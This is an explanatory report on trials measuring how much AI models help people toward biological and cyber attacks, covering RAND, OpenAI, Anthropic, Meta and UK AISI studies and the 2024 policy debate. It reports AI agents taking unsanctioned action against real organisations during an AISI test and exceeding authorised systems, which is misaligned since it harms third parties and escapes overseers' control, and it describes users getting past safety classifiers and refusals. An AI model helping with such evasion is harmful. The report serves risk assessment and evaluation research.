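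Short trials understate what people can eventually achieve, but they don't necessarily understate uplift. In Active Site's trial, people with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. If saving time is all a model does, someone with a year to spare gains little from it. But a longer trial would show more uplift if people without models get permanently stuck on problems a model could have helped them solve.

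Several smaller conditions probably had different effects on success and on uplift.

| Condition in the trial | Success compared with a real attacker's | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's participants could not ask anyone for help | Understated | Probably overstated, because a chatbot can partly replace an adviser |
| RAND's teams could not use printed material or the dark web | Understated | Probably overstated, because the control teams lost an alternative to the model |
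| OpenAI's participants worked alone | Understated for organised groups | Unclear |
| Active Site paid participants by the hour | Probably understated, because an attacker may be more determined | Unclear |

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases outside any trial in which trained scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The scientists either were in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude or had reached it through intermediaries that got around its restrictions.

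In the first case, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and later sent some sensitive requests to other companies' models.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The safeguards limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help "primarily clerical".

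The third case involved the virus family that includes smallpox. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers did not block it because the research focused on weakening a virus. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins. One was explicitly looking for new painkillers and other medicines, and the other asked Claude to keep descriptions of the proteins vague in progress reports.

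The cases show that trained scientists, some with state support, want help from these models with potentially dangerous research. Neither laboratory trial studied people like them. Anthropic had designed its classifier mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, so the work on toxins went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic's tests had shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the company says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

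The cases had no control group, so they can't show how much Claude helped. The scientists might have done equally well with a search engine and a colleague. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a lot of time, but it doesn't show that the experiments would work or that Claude could help carry them out. Anthropic also chose the most notable activity it had found. In a separate 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it called "adversarial state institutions", it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

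The cases also don't reveal what the scientists intended. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, went further than Anthropic, which did not assert that anyone meant harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz as saying that it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He noted that the American military also funds research on infectious diseases, to protect its troops. Another specialist told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European counterparts. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't investigate further.

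### Can the concern be tested?

Someone who feared in 2023 that novices would misuse AI can respond to a null result by pointing to experts, then to new pathogens, then to next year's models. If they can always say that the trial tested the wrong threat, no trial could count against their concern.

This is a fair complaint about some of the warnings. Soice and colleagues, for example, predicted that language models would make pandemic viruses accessible to people with little laboratory training. Anyone who made that prediction and now says that beginners were never the real danger has abandoned it. The complaint is less fair to OpenAI, which recruited experts and distinguished access from novelty two years before Active Site published its results.

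Waiting for an attack is not a reasonable test. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI says it does not think it acceptable to wait and see whether one happens before deciding on safeguards. Years without an attack would also prove little, because attacks are rare anyway.

A testable claim about uplift would have to specify in advance the people, task, model, time limit and smallest gain that would matter. Amazon's framework already requires researchers to define the steps of the attack before a study begins, and counts only attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. Choosing the smallest gain that matters is harder, and Hong and colleagues note that specialists have not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

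For novices, Righetti's threshold is a good candidate: an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates able to make influenza virus, plus "satisfactory" attack plans. Researchers could test people on a harmless, somewhat easier task instead. A gain clearly below 10 points on that task would count against the concern for the model tested, as Active Site's result did for mid-2025 chatbots. A larger gain would not prove that people could do the harder task, but it would justify further tests.

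Righetti's figures also imply that an effective AI coach would double the share of laboratory biology PhDs who can make a virus, from 20% to 40%. Researchers could test this with a harmless task that about 20% of such people can complete unaided. They would need roughly 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, so the trial would be about the size of Active Site's. Experts vary more than beginners, so it might be better for each person to do two matched tasks, one with the model and one without, in random order. If the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase in success rate were well below 20 percentage points, those who fear expert uplift should accept that the model tested does not help experts that much on that kind of task.

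New pathogens are the hardest part of the concern to test. Esvelt proposes that biologists who privately know of a hazard should check, in secure conditions, whether each new model can reason about it. He expects models to succeed first with people who already know the threat, then with experts who don't, and finally with unskilled users, although a model could skip a stage. Researchers could check this rough order, but few suitable hazards exist, and publishing the test could reveal the hazard.

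## Later trials, with newer models, that found uplift

RAND and OpenAI published null results in January 2024 for models from 2023. Several later trials of similar written tasks found uplift, as would be expected if the earlier results held only for models of that age. In these trials, from 2025 onward, people with newer models wrote better plans and laboratory protocols than people with only the internet, and answered far more biology questions correctly. But Active Site's participants used some of the same models and gained little in the laboratory, so progress in AI can't fully explain the difference in results.

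### The trial behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it is the easiest alternative to access. According to the Future of Life Institute, each group had eight to ten people, recruited through two contractors, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

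The technical primer *Claude 4* reports that the internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The ratio is 2.53, just under Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable uplift. The primer gives both averages as "± 13%" without explaining what the 13 refers to. If it is the standard deviation of individual scores, which is the most favourable reading, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write plans, but it was too small to show whether the uplift was above or below Anthropic's limit.

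The control group's score also heavily affects whether a model can reach a limit expressed as a ratio. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. If that group had scored 36% or more, no model could have reached 2.8.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 rules, which require stronger barriers to misuse and better protection against theft of the model's weights. The rules are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these measures, but its policy required them for any model that it could not show to be sufficiently far below the danger threshold. It also said it had begun preparing the measures in advance, although its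 previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them.

Ho and Berg questioned whether the evaluations supported the decision, which Anthropic described as "precautionary and provisional". The evaluations did not prove that Opus 4 was dangerous. According to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, both Claude 4 models released that month made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". But the test under Anthropic's rule was whether the company could exclude the danger, and a trial with fewer than a dozen people per group could not do that. OpenAI had faced similar uncertainty over o1-preview in 2024 and concluded that the model did not enable non-experts.

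### Novices on written tasks

The largest effect for novices writing protocols comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The report covers models released up to October 2025. Non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery, which means producing virus from genetic material. Those using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using only the internet (2.8 to 7.9, assumed to be a 95% interval).

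This is an odds ratio, so it does not mean "almost five times as likely". The institute did not publish the success rates, and any of these would fit the ratio.

| Feasible protocols without AI | Feasible protocols with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The institute did not give the number of participants either. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need at least 260 or so protocols to produce an interval as narrow as the one it reported, although one person may have written several. The study was therefore probably much larger than Anthropic's, and even the lower end of its interval is a substantial effect. The institute scores AI-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It tested a selection of those protocols in a laboratory to check the scores.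 If it judged the non-experts' protocols in the same way, "feasible" means more than that a protocol reads well, but it does not mean that a beginner has made the protocol work.

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, tested 57 novices across eight sets of tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computer task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

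Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat the experts, who had used the internet but no AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have been less time than the novices had. Many questions required people to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Unaided novices rarely manage that, and a low starting score makes a large ratio easier to reach. The study covers a wide range of questions, but just ten people answered most of the written ones.

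The models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, because the novices asked poor questions or did not know which answers to trust. Refusals were a smaller problem than they had been for RAND's teams. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

### Biologists with newer models

Anthropic's later trials have mostly recruited people with doctorates, because the company now treats its leading models as though they might already help novices. It finds it harder to tell whether a model can replace the few specialists who could develop a new kind of weapon.

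To test Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked biologists to write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus for which a method was already published. The ten with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the 11 with only the internet. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar trial of Claude Mythos Preview. Six biologists had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview without safeguards. Each had 16 hours to work, and none had expertise in biological weapons or defence.

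The biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 on a 96-point marking scheme converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but with groups of 12 and six, only a gap of about one standard deviation or more could have reached significance. The true gain may well be smaller than Anthropic observed.

OpenAI's GPT-4 trial also gave PhD biologists a model that did not refuse, and their accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten. Converted to the same scale, the gain with Mythos Preview was 2.7 points, about three times as much. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scoring differed, but it suggests that safeguards alone do not explain the change since 2024.

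The marking scheme also listed 18 errors that would each make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of them on average, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because its users had three days to complete the task while the earlier group had four. The best protocol still contained two fatal errors. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and no group came close.

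Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times as an agent, with tools but no biologist. These attempts averaged 4.0 fatal errors and scored at or above the median of the biologists who used the model. As in the Scale AI study, the human users added little to what the model could write alone.

Anthropic ran a smaller trial on chemical weapons for Claude Mythos 5, whose system card appeared in June 2026. Seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" but no scores. It also had five teams use the model to develop plans for a biological attack. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Because every team had the model, the trial could not measure how much it improved the plans.

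### Why the laboratory result can still be right

Anthropic's 2025 planning trial used Opus 4, which Active Site's participants could also use. The Scale AI study and the Active Site trial both included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Scale AI study, novices with these models were about four times as accurate on written questions, but Active Site's pooled estimate for laboratory tasks was a 1.4-fold gain, with an upper limit of about 2.6. Since the models were largely the same, the difference in results must come mainly from the tasks and the people.

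Comparing only written tasks gives the explanation based on old models much more support. RAND's teams gained nothing measurable from 2023 models, and OpenAI's participants gained a little. The AI Security Institute's tests fit this timing. It first saw a model outperform experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024 and first saw models write feasible protocols late that year, both after RAND and OpenAI had published. A chatbot that could not write a workable protocol in 2023 was unlikely to help a beginner write one.

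Scores for written protocols can rise substantially without any change in practical success. A protocol with four fatal errors earns a higher mark than one with six and would be easier for a specialist to repair, but a beginner who followed either would fail. In the Mythos Preview trial, scores were 1.7 times as high with the model, but nobody in any group produced a complete protocol, so none would have worked as written. Anthropic added that a large gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because this kind of work is difficult for experts too.

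It matters, then, whether the user can catch the model's mistakes. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described in September 2026, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while other users carried them forward. The model presented optimistic plans and revised them only when someone objected. Testers found scale-up errors of a factor of ten or more, and some yield and dose figures were guesses. A specialist can get good work out of a model like this, but a novice may get a confident-sounding plan with the errors still in it, as roughly happened to many of Active Site's participants in cloning. The Security Institute likewise found in 2025 that models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a construct but often failed to put them together in the right order.

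The UK AI Security Institute has also studied novices in a laboratory. It reported that people with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. This is compatible with Active Site's finding, because some of Active Site's participants also succeeded at hard tasks, both with and without models. The institute did not say how many people took part, what they did, how many succeeded or how a group without AI performed. Active Site found no clear benefit from heavier use. Determined people may both ask more questions and succeed more often, so the link the institute reported is weak evidence that the model made the difference. The institute said it aimed to publish more of its laboratory results, but until it does, they cannot outweigh a trial with published numbers.

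### Trials without a comparison group

Some of the strongest statements about uplift in 2026 come from exercises in which every participant had the model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and asked each pair for a strategy to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

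Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish that. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell which work was theirs. Both results are consistent with a real but modest advantage for specialists.

The figures for time saved are also hard to interpret. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, participants worked on two new tasks, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's report that 13 of 16 people on the first task and 14 of 16 on the second thought their task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without it. That is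 far below the average of 72.5 days they gave for Mythos 5, presumably because the tasks differed, not because the newer model helped less. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

RAND's study showed that participants' opinions are a poor substitute for a control group. Still, in 27 of 32 answers, participants said a task was impossible without the model, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that the model saved no time. These exercises cannot measure the size of the effect, and they provide no evidence that the resulting plans would work.

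### Who is reporting

Much of the evidence of uplift after 2024 comes from Anthropic, which sells the models it tests. A finding that a model is dangerous helps the company by advertising the model's abilities and supporting the case for regulation that Amodei made to the Senate, but it also costs money because safeguards drive away legitimate users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, to block about 85% fewer biology requests. The company wanted to reduce false alarms, and it kept its restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology.

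It is hard to predict which way these incentives would bias a trial, so independent checks are more useful than guesses about motive. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare specialists needed for a new weapon. But it objects that this conclusion relied on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the help with chemical weapons. Two of those three thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero, so one more expert could change the overall impression. The review also found no sign that Anthropic had let an outside body check its chemical and biological assessment, although Anthropic had done so for other risks.

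The results could understate the risk. Anthropic generally runs these tests on a version of the model without safeguards, and it noticed that these versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 sometimes still refused dangerous tasks or did them badly. The company thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions, but it did not publish a comparison, so outsiders can't check.

Researchers outside Anthropic have also found uplift on written tasks, so the case for it does not depend on trusting the company. The Security Institute has no model to sell, and its study of non-experts was probably much larger than any of Anthropic's trials. Scale AI and SecureBio found a large effect in a different kind of test. There is weaker evidence on the more important question of whether doing better on written tasks leads to success in a laboratory.

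### How long a null result lasts

In September 2026, Anthropic still could not say with confidence whether its models would significantly help people who have basic training, 16 months after it first took precautions in case they would. One reason is that the experiments that could settle the question take longer than developing new models. Active Site's trial took more than a year in all, and its results appeared about six months after the last session. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic alone produced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, two to three months apart. The results of a laboratory trial that began with Mythos Preview would probably appear after the other three models had come out.

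Positive results are likely to stay valid longer than null results. If people wrote better protocols with a 2025 model, they will probably do so with its successors, apart from occasional setbacks like that of Opus 4.6. After a null result, though, the next model may still help. How quickly a null result goes out of date depends on why people failed. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants in cloning, so that part of the result is already doubtful. Failures of sterile technique may persist longer, since better text does less to prevent them.

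Along with a null result, researchers could publish the steps where the model failed to help people, then test each new model on those steps, which would take days instead of a year. If a new model passed, that would show that the old result no longer applies, though not that the new model helps novices. The success rate of people without AI should change more slowly than the models do, so researchers could use it to plan a repeat trial. It could not fully replace a new control group, since the new participants might differ from the old ones.

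The review of Mythos 5.1 recommends a faster approach, developing new automated tests aimed at the main obstacles to building a weapon. The existing tests have become much less useful as warnings. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 22%, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored between 56% and 59%, and it is hard to tell from these scores which of the three would be most useful to a beginner. Automated tests can show that another laboratory trial is needed, but, as with o3, a high score can't predict the trial's result. Active Site's finding is good evidence about the chatbots of mid-2025 but weak evidence about later ones, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of a 2026 model.

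## Uplift studies of cyberattacks

Two trials, one by Meta in 2024 and one that RAND finished in January 2026, generally found that AI did not significantly improve people's ability to break into computer systems. Researchers have since retested the second trial's tasks with 2026 models, and by April 2026, AI agents could complete all of them with almost no human help. The null results may have been accurate for the chatbots people used, but they were a poor guide to what later AI agents could do.

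### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Before Meta released Llama 3's weights in July 2024, it tested whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks as well as biological attacks. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes a cyberattack trial with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts, with experience such as testing companies' defences professionally. The other 31 were classed as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and could use a command line, so they had much more technical skill than the general public.

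Each participant had an hour to break into a practice computer with the help of a search engine. They then had an hour to break into a different one using both the search engine and Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model. The model's safeguards were off. It worked only as a chatbot, so participants had to copy text between it and the computer they were using. Wan and colleagues divided the task into four phases, from finding out what was running on the target to taking full control of it. They recorded how many phases participants completed and how long each phase took.

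Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, a gain of 22% (p = 0.34). Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model (p = 0.75). Novices who reached the same phase in both hours were about nine minutes faster with the model, and experts about two minutes faster. No novice took full control of a target in either hour.

The trial could easily have missed a useful effect. If the phases are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the novices' gain runs from a decrease of about 25% to an increase of nearly 100%. Novices averaged only 1.3 of the four phases even with the model, so there was also a partial floor effect. Everyone used the model second, so practice in the first hour could have inflated its measured benefit, and tiredness or an upcoming meeting could have reduced it.

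Wan and colleagues list these problems themselves. They write in their appendix that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or bias, but in the main text they call the uplift "negligible". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's main paper on the release, reports "insignificant uplift", which is true only in the statistical sense.

Meta had better evidence from a separate test in which Llama 3 405B tried to carry out a simulated attack by itself. The model could survey a network but rarely got much further. Wan and colleagues concluded that the risk of autonomous attacks was low, but warned that they had not tried more elaborate prompting or agent software, which might have improved the model's performance.

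### RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned a larger trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading AI models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other half had no access to AI. Participants worked through three chains of tasks, each representing a complete attack.

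Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The differences in chain completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. Aguirre and colleagues report "limited" evidence that novices gained more from AI than technical participants did.

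| | Meta, 2024 | RAND, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts | 157 people of different skill levels, none of them expert attackers |
| Comparison | The same people, first without the model and then with it | Half with AI, half without |
| Time | One hour with the model | Eight hours |
| Model | Llama 3 405B, safeguards off | Leading 2025 chatbots, which sometimes refused |
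| Novices | 22% more phases completed | 18 points more completions on the easiest chain |
| More skilled people | 6% fewer phases completed | 5 points more completions on the easiest chain |

An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. If half of the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them. If AI truly raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%, a trial with groups that small would find a significant difference only about four times in ten.

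Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. The danger differs from that of a model that solves the hardest step, because onboarding uplift could increase the number of people who get far enough to become a threat, even if each still needs help later.

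Refusals slowed participants down. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those refused had to follow up three or more times. Attackers could avoid refusals by using open-weight models. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### The same tasks a few months later

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run programs on a computer, using the company's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in less than an hour, at a total cost of under $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a program hung. These results describe what agents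 could do in April 2026. RAND published the original trial on 28 May, so its null result was already out of date as a guide to the risk.

The retest has several limitations. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, so it is only an inference that any novice who can install it could do the same, though a reasonable one given how simple their instructions were. One model built on progress another had left on a target, so at least one solution did not start from scratch. Nobody was defending the targets. RAND changed both the models and the way of using them, so the retest can't show how much each contributed. People given an agent instead of a chatbot in 2025 might have done much better than the trial's participants.

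Anyone extrapolating from the first two trials would have expected a third null result. A change can seem sudden partly because an attack has many steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time completes all ten in only 11% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes them 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore barely change the rate of complete attacks at first, then raise it sharply.

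AISI measures this progress by the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete on their own, where length is the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, the length would have grown three- to fourfold between the start of RAND's trial and its publication.

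Trials with people have now found large effects too. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). One randomly chosen person in each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. After eight hours, people with AI averaged 66 points for the weaknesses they had found, compared with 27 for people without it. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest score came from someone without it.

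This trial was smaller than Meta's, yet its result was highly significant (p < 0.001). The effect was large, the pairing removed some of the variation between people, and all 40 participants got at least a first foothold in the network, so there was no floor effect. The participants were not beginners, so the trial didn't measure what a complete novice would gain.

Evidence about less skilled people supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found that novices got nearly one step further on average with code written by mid-2025 models. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a hacking competition in which about 73% of teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But teams chose whether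 to use AI, and those that did may have been keener or better prepared.

### What is easier to learn about cyberattacks

Researchers can usually tell within hours whether someone has taken control of a computer, but they need weeks to find out whether a novice can grow a virus. Meta held all its sessions in two weeks, and RAND could repeat its challenges with new models in less time than one of Active Site's participants needed to learn cell culture. Cybersecurity researchers can also let people attempt something very close to the dangerous task on a purpose-built, isolated network, whereas biologists have to use a harmless substitute and then argue about how similar it is.

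Cyber tests have to be properly isolated from real systems, though. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. People can lose control of an agent even while they are working with it. In Yu and colleagues' trial, 15 of the 20 people with AI went beyond the systems they had permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without it.

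Cyberattacks are also common enough for researchers to watch misuse develop. In May 2026, Google reported that it had caught an attacker with a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Google believed AI had helped develop the tool, which made this the first such case it had found. In August, it counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers were exploiting, up from an average of eight a month in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

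Such figures have no control group, so they don't show how many of the flaws attackers would have found without AI. They also don't show whether the attackers were novices. But they can show that something has changed since the last trial, a kind of warning that is mostly missing in biology.

### When the model does the work

Comparing people with and without a model makes sense if the person does the task and the model helps. Suppose instead that an agent succeeds at 90% of a set of tasks no matter who starts it. A novice who would succeed at 5% of them alone gains 85 percentage points, and a professional who would succeed at 70% gains 20. These gains differ only because the two people had different abilities to begin with. Neither gain adds anything to the 90% success rate as a measure of how dangerous the agent is.

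Measuring uplift per attempt can even get the direction of AI's effect wrong. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that one hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks from 25 September 2026 and succeeded at about 100 companies. The hacker did no further work after starting them. The AI cost about $5,000, or $50 per company breached. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) adds that a security researcher watched the break-ins as they happened.

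The agents succeeded in about 8% of their attempts. A skilled person who could break into half of the sites they tried, but had time for only ten, would be six times as successful per attempt but get into only five sites, compared with the agents' 100. A trial that gave each participant a single target would find that the agents made the attacker less successful, because it would not measure how easily they can try again.

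In November 2026, Google described what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. Otto reports that Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that automatically found and exploited weaknesses, and that the stolen data appeared to come from French websites in media, entertainment and education. The hackers chose to use the system, but their skill went into setting it up, so a trial that measured how well they attacked a target with AI's help would have missed most of what made them dangerous. In the AISI incident, nobody had asked for an attack on real organisations, so there was no human attacker whose uplift a trial could measure.

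Testing what an AI agent can do by itself avoids part of this problem. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Performance improved as AISI allowed each model more computing power, so a test that allows little can understate the danger from an attacker who has more. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such tests now need active defenders because agents are close to solving every test with undefended targets.

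Human trials are still useful for tasks that agents cannot yet finish. Yu and colleagues also ran their agent alone for the same eight hours. It scored 76, above the average for people who had its help, but never got past the outer part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 people working with the agent got past it, compared with three of the 20 working without it. A single run of one agent is weak evidence, but it suggests that people contributed judgement about where to go next, and that people and the agent together could do things neither usually managed alone.

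Marginal risk still applies, but it now means how many more attacks would succeed with the new agent available than with only existing tools, including last year's agents. That number depends on the agent's success rate, how much it costs to use, and how often people could use it.

### How much of this applies to biology

The lesson applies most directly to work that people do on a computer, such as planning the cloning task in Active Site's trial. Researchers could give that planning problem to a new agent and have an answer within a day. The result might not match RAND's, given the best model's low scores on *BenchBench-Cloning*, but a sudden change is more likely in computer work than in the hands-on tasks.

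Laboratory work is different because an agent can't do it by typing, so someone still needs the practical skill. Repeated attempts are also much harder. When an agent fails to break into a website, the failure shows quickly and the agent can try the next site for a few dollars. Each failed attempt at cell culture takes days of work and uses up materials, so a hundred failures would exhaust most people working alone.

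For these reasons, the speed of change in cybersecurity is a poor basis for predicting when novices will be able to make a virus. It does show that researchers can't assume a null result from people using chatbots also holds for agents. Biology also lacks a steady stream of small attacks that would reveal when an old result no longer holds, so researchers would have to repeat the trials to find out. Automated laboratories could make biology more like cybersecurity. If an agent could order physical work and read the results without a skilled person in between, researchers would need to test what the agent and the laboratory could make together. Measuring how much a novice improves would then be as uninformative as it now is for the easier kinds of hacking.

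## How the null findings were used in the 2024 policy debates

When American policymakers debated AI and biological weapons in 2024, RAND and OpenAI had published their null results, but nobody had yet published a laboratory trial. The federal government was considering whether to restrict open-weight models, and California's governor was deciding whether to sign a safety bill covering the largest models. Neither government imposed restrictions, and both gave a lack of evidence as one of their reasons. Yet the main documents in these debates seldom cite the RAND and OpenAI results.

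### The marginal-risk paper

Much of the vocabulary in the debate over open weights came from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Most of its 25 authors were academics, but some worked at Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, which all have an interest in openness. They argued that anyone who warns about open-weight models should show the marginal risk, meaning the risk those models add beyond that of closed models and older technology. A full analysis would describe the threat, the existing risk and defences, the evidence of marginal risk, how easily society could defend itself, and the assumptions behind the conclusion.

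Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found only one complete analysis, on child sexual abuse material. Their biology example, the Llama 2 hackathon by Gopal and colleagues, described the threat clearly and covered existing defences in part, but lacked the other four elements, including any comparison with the internet. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily flawed. They also used the framework to support concern, arguing that open models were making fake sexual images of real people considerably easier to produce.

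Kapoor and colleagues cited the two trials in a footnote as finding that access to language models "does not significantly increase access to information" needed for an attack, compared with the internet. This roughly describes OpenAI's trial, which scored written answers, but it fits RAND's less well, because RAND scored whole plans. Readers could also easily misread "significantly" as "substantially".

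Both trials were relevant to chatbots in general, but neither measured how much risk the release of weights adds, which was the paper's main question. GPT-4 is a closed model, and RAND tested its two unnamed models only with their safeguards on, whereas users of an open-weight model can remove them. Kapoor and colleagues did not rely much on the trials. They thought it more important that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack, in which case controls on later steps could do more good.

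### The comments to NTIA

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required a report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the report. It asked for public comments and received 332.

Kapoor, Bommasani and 19 others sent a comment, which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published (Stanford HAI, 2024). They wrote that, outside the field of abusive sexual images, concern about misuse was warranted but requirements on developers should rest on "substantial empirical evidence". They cited their own paper but neither of the trials.

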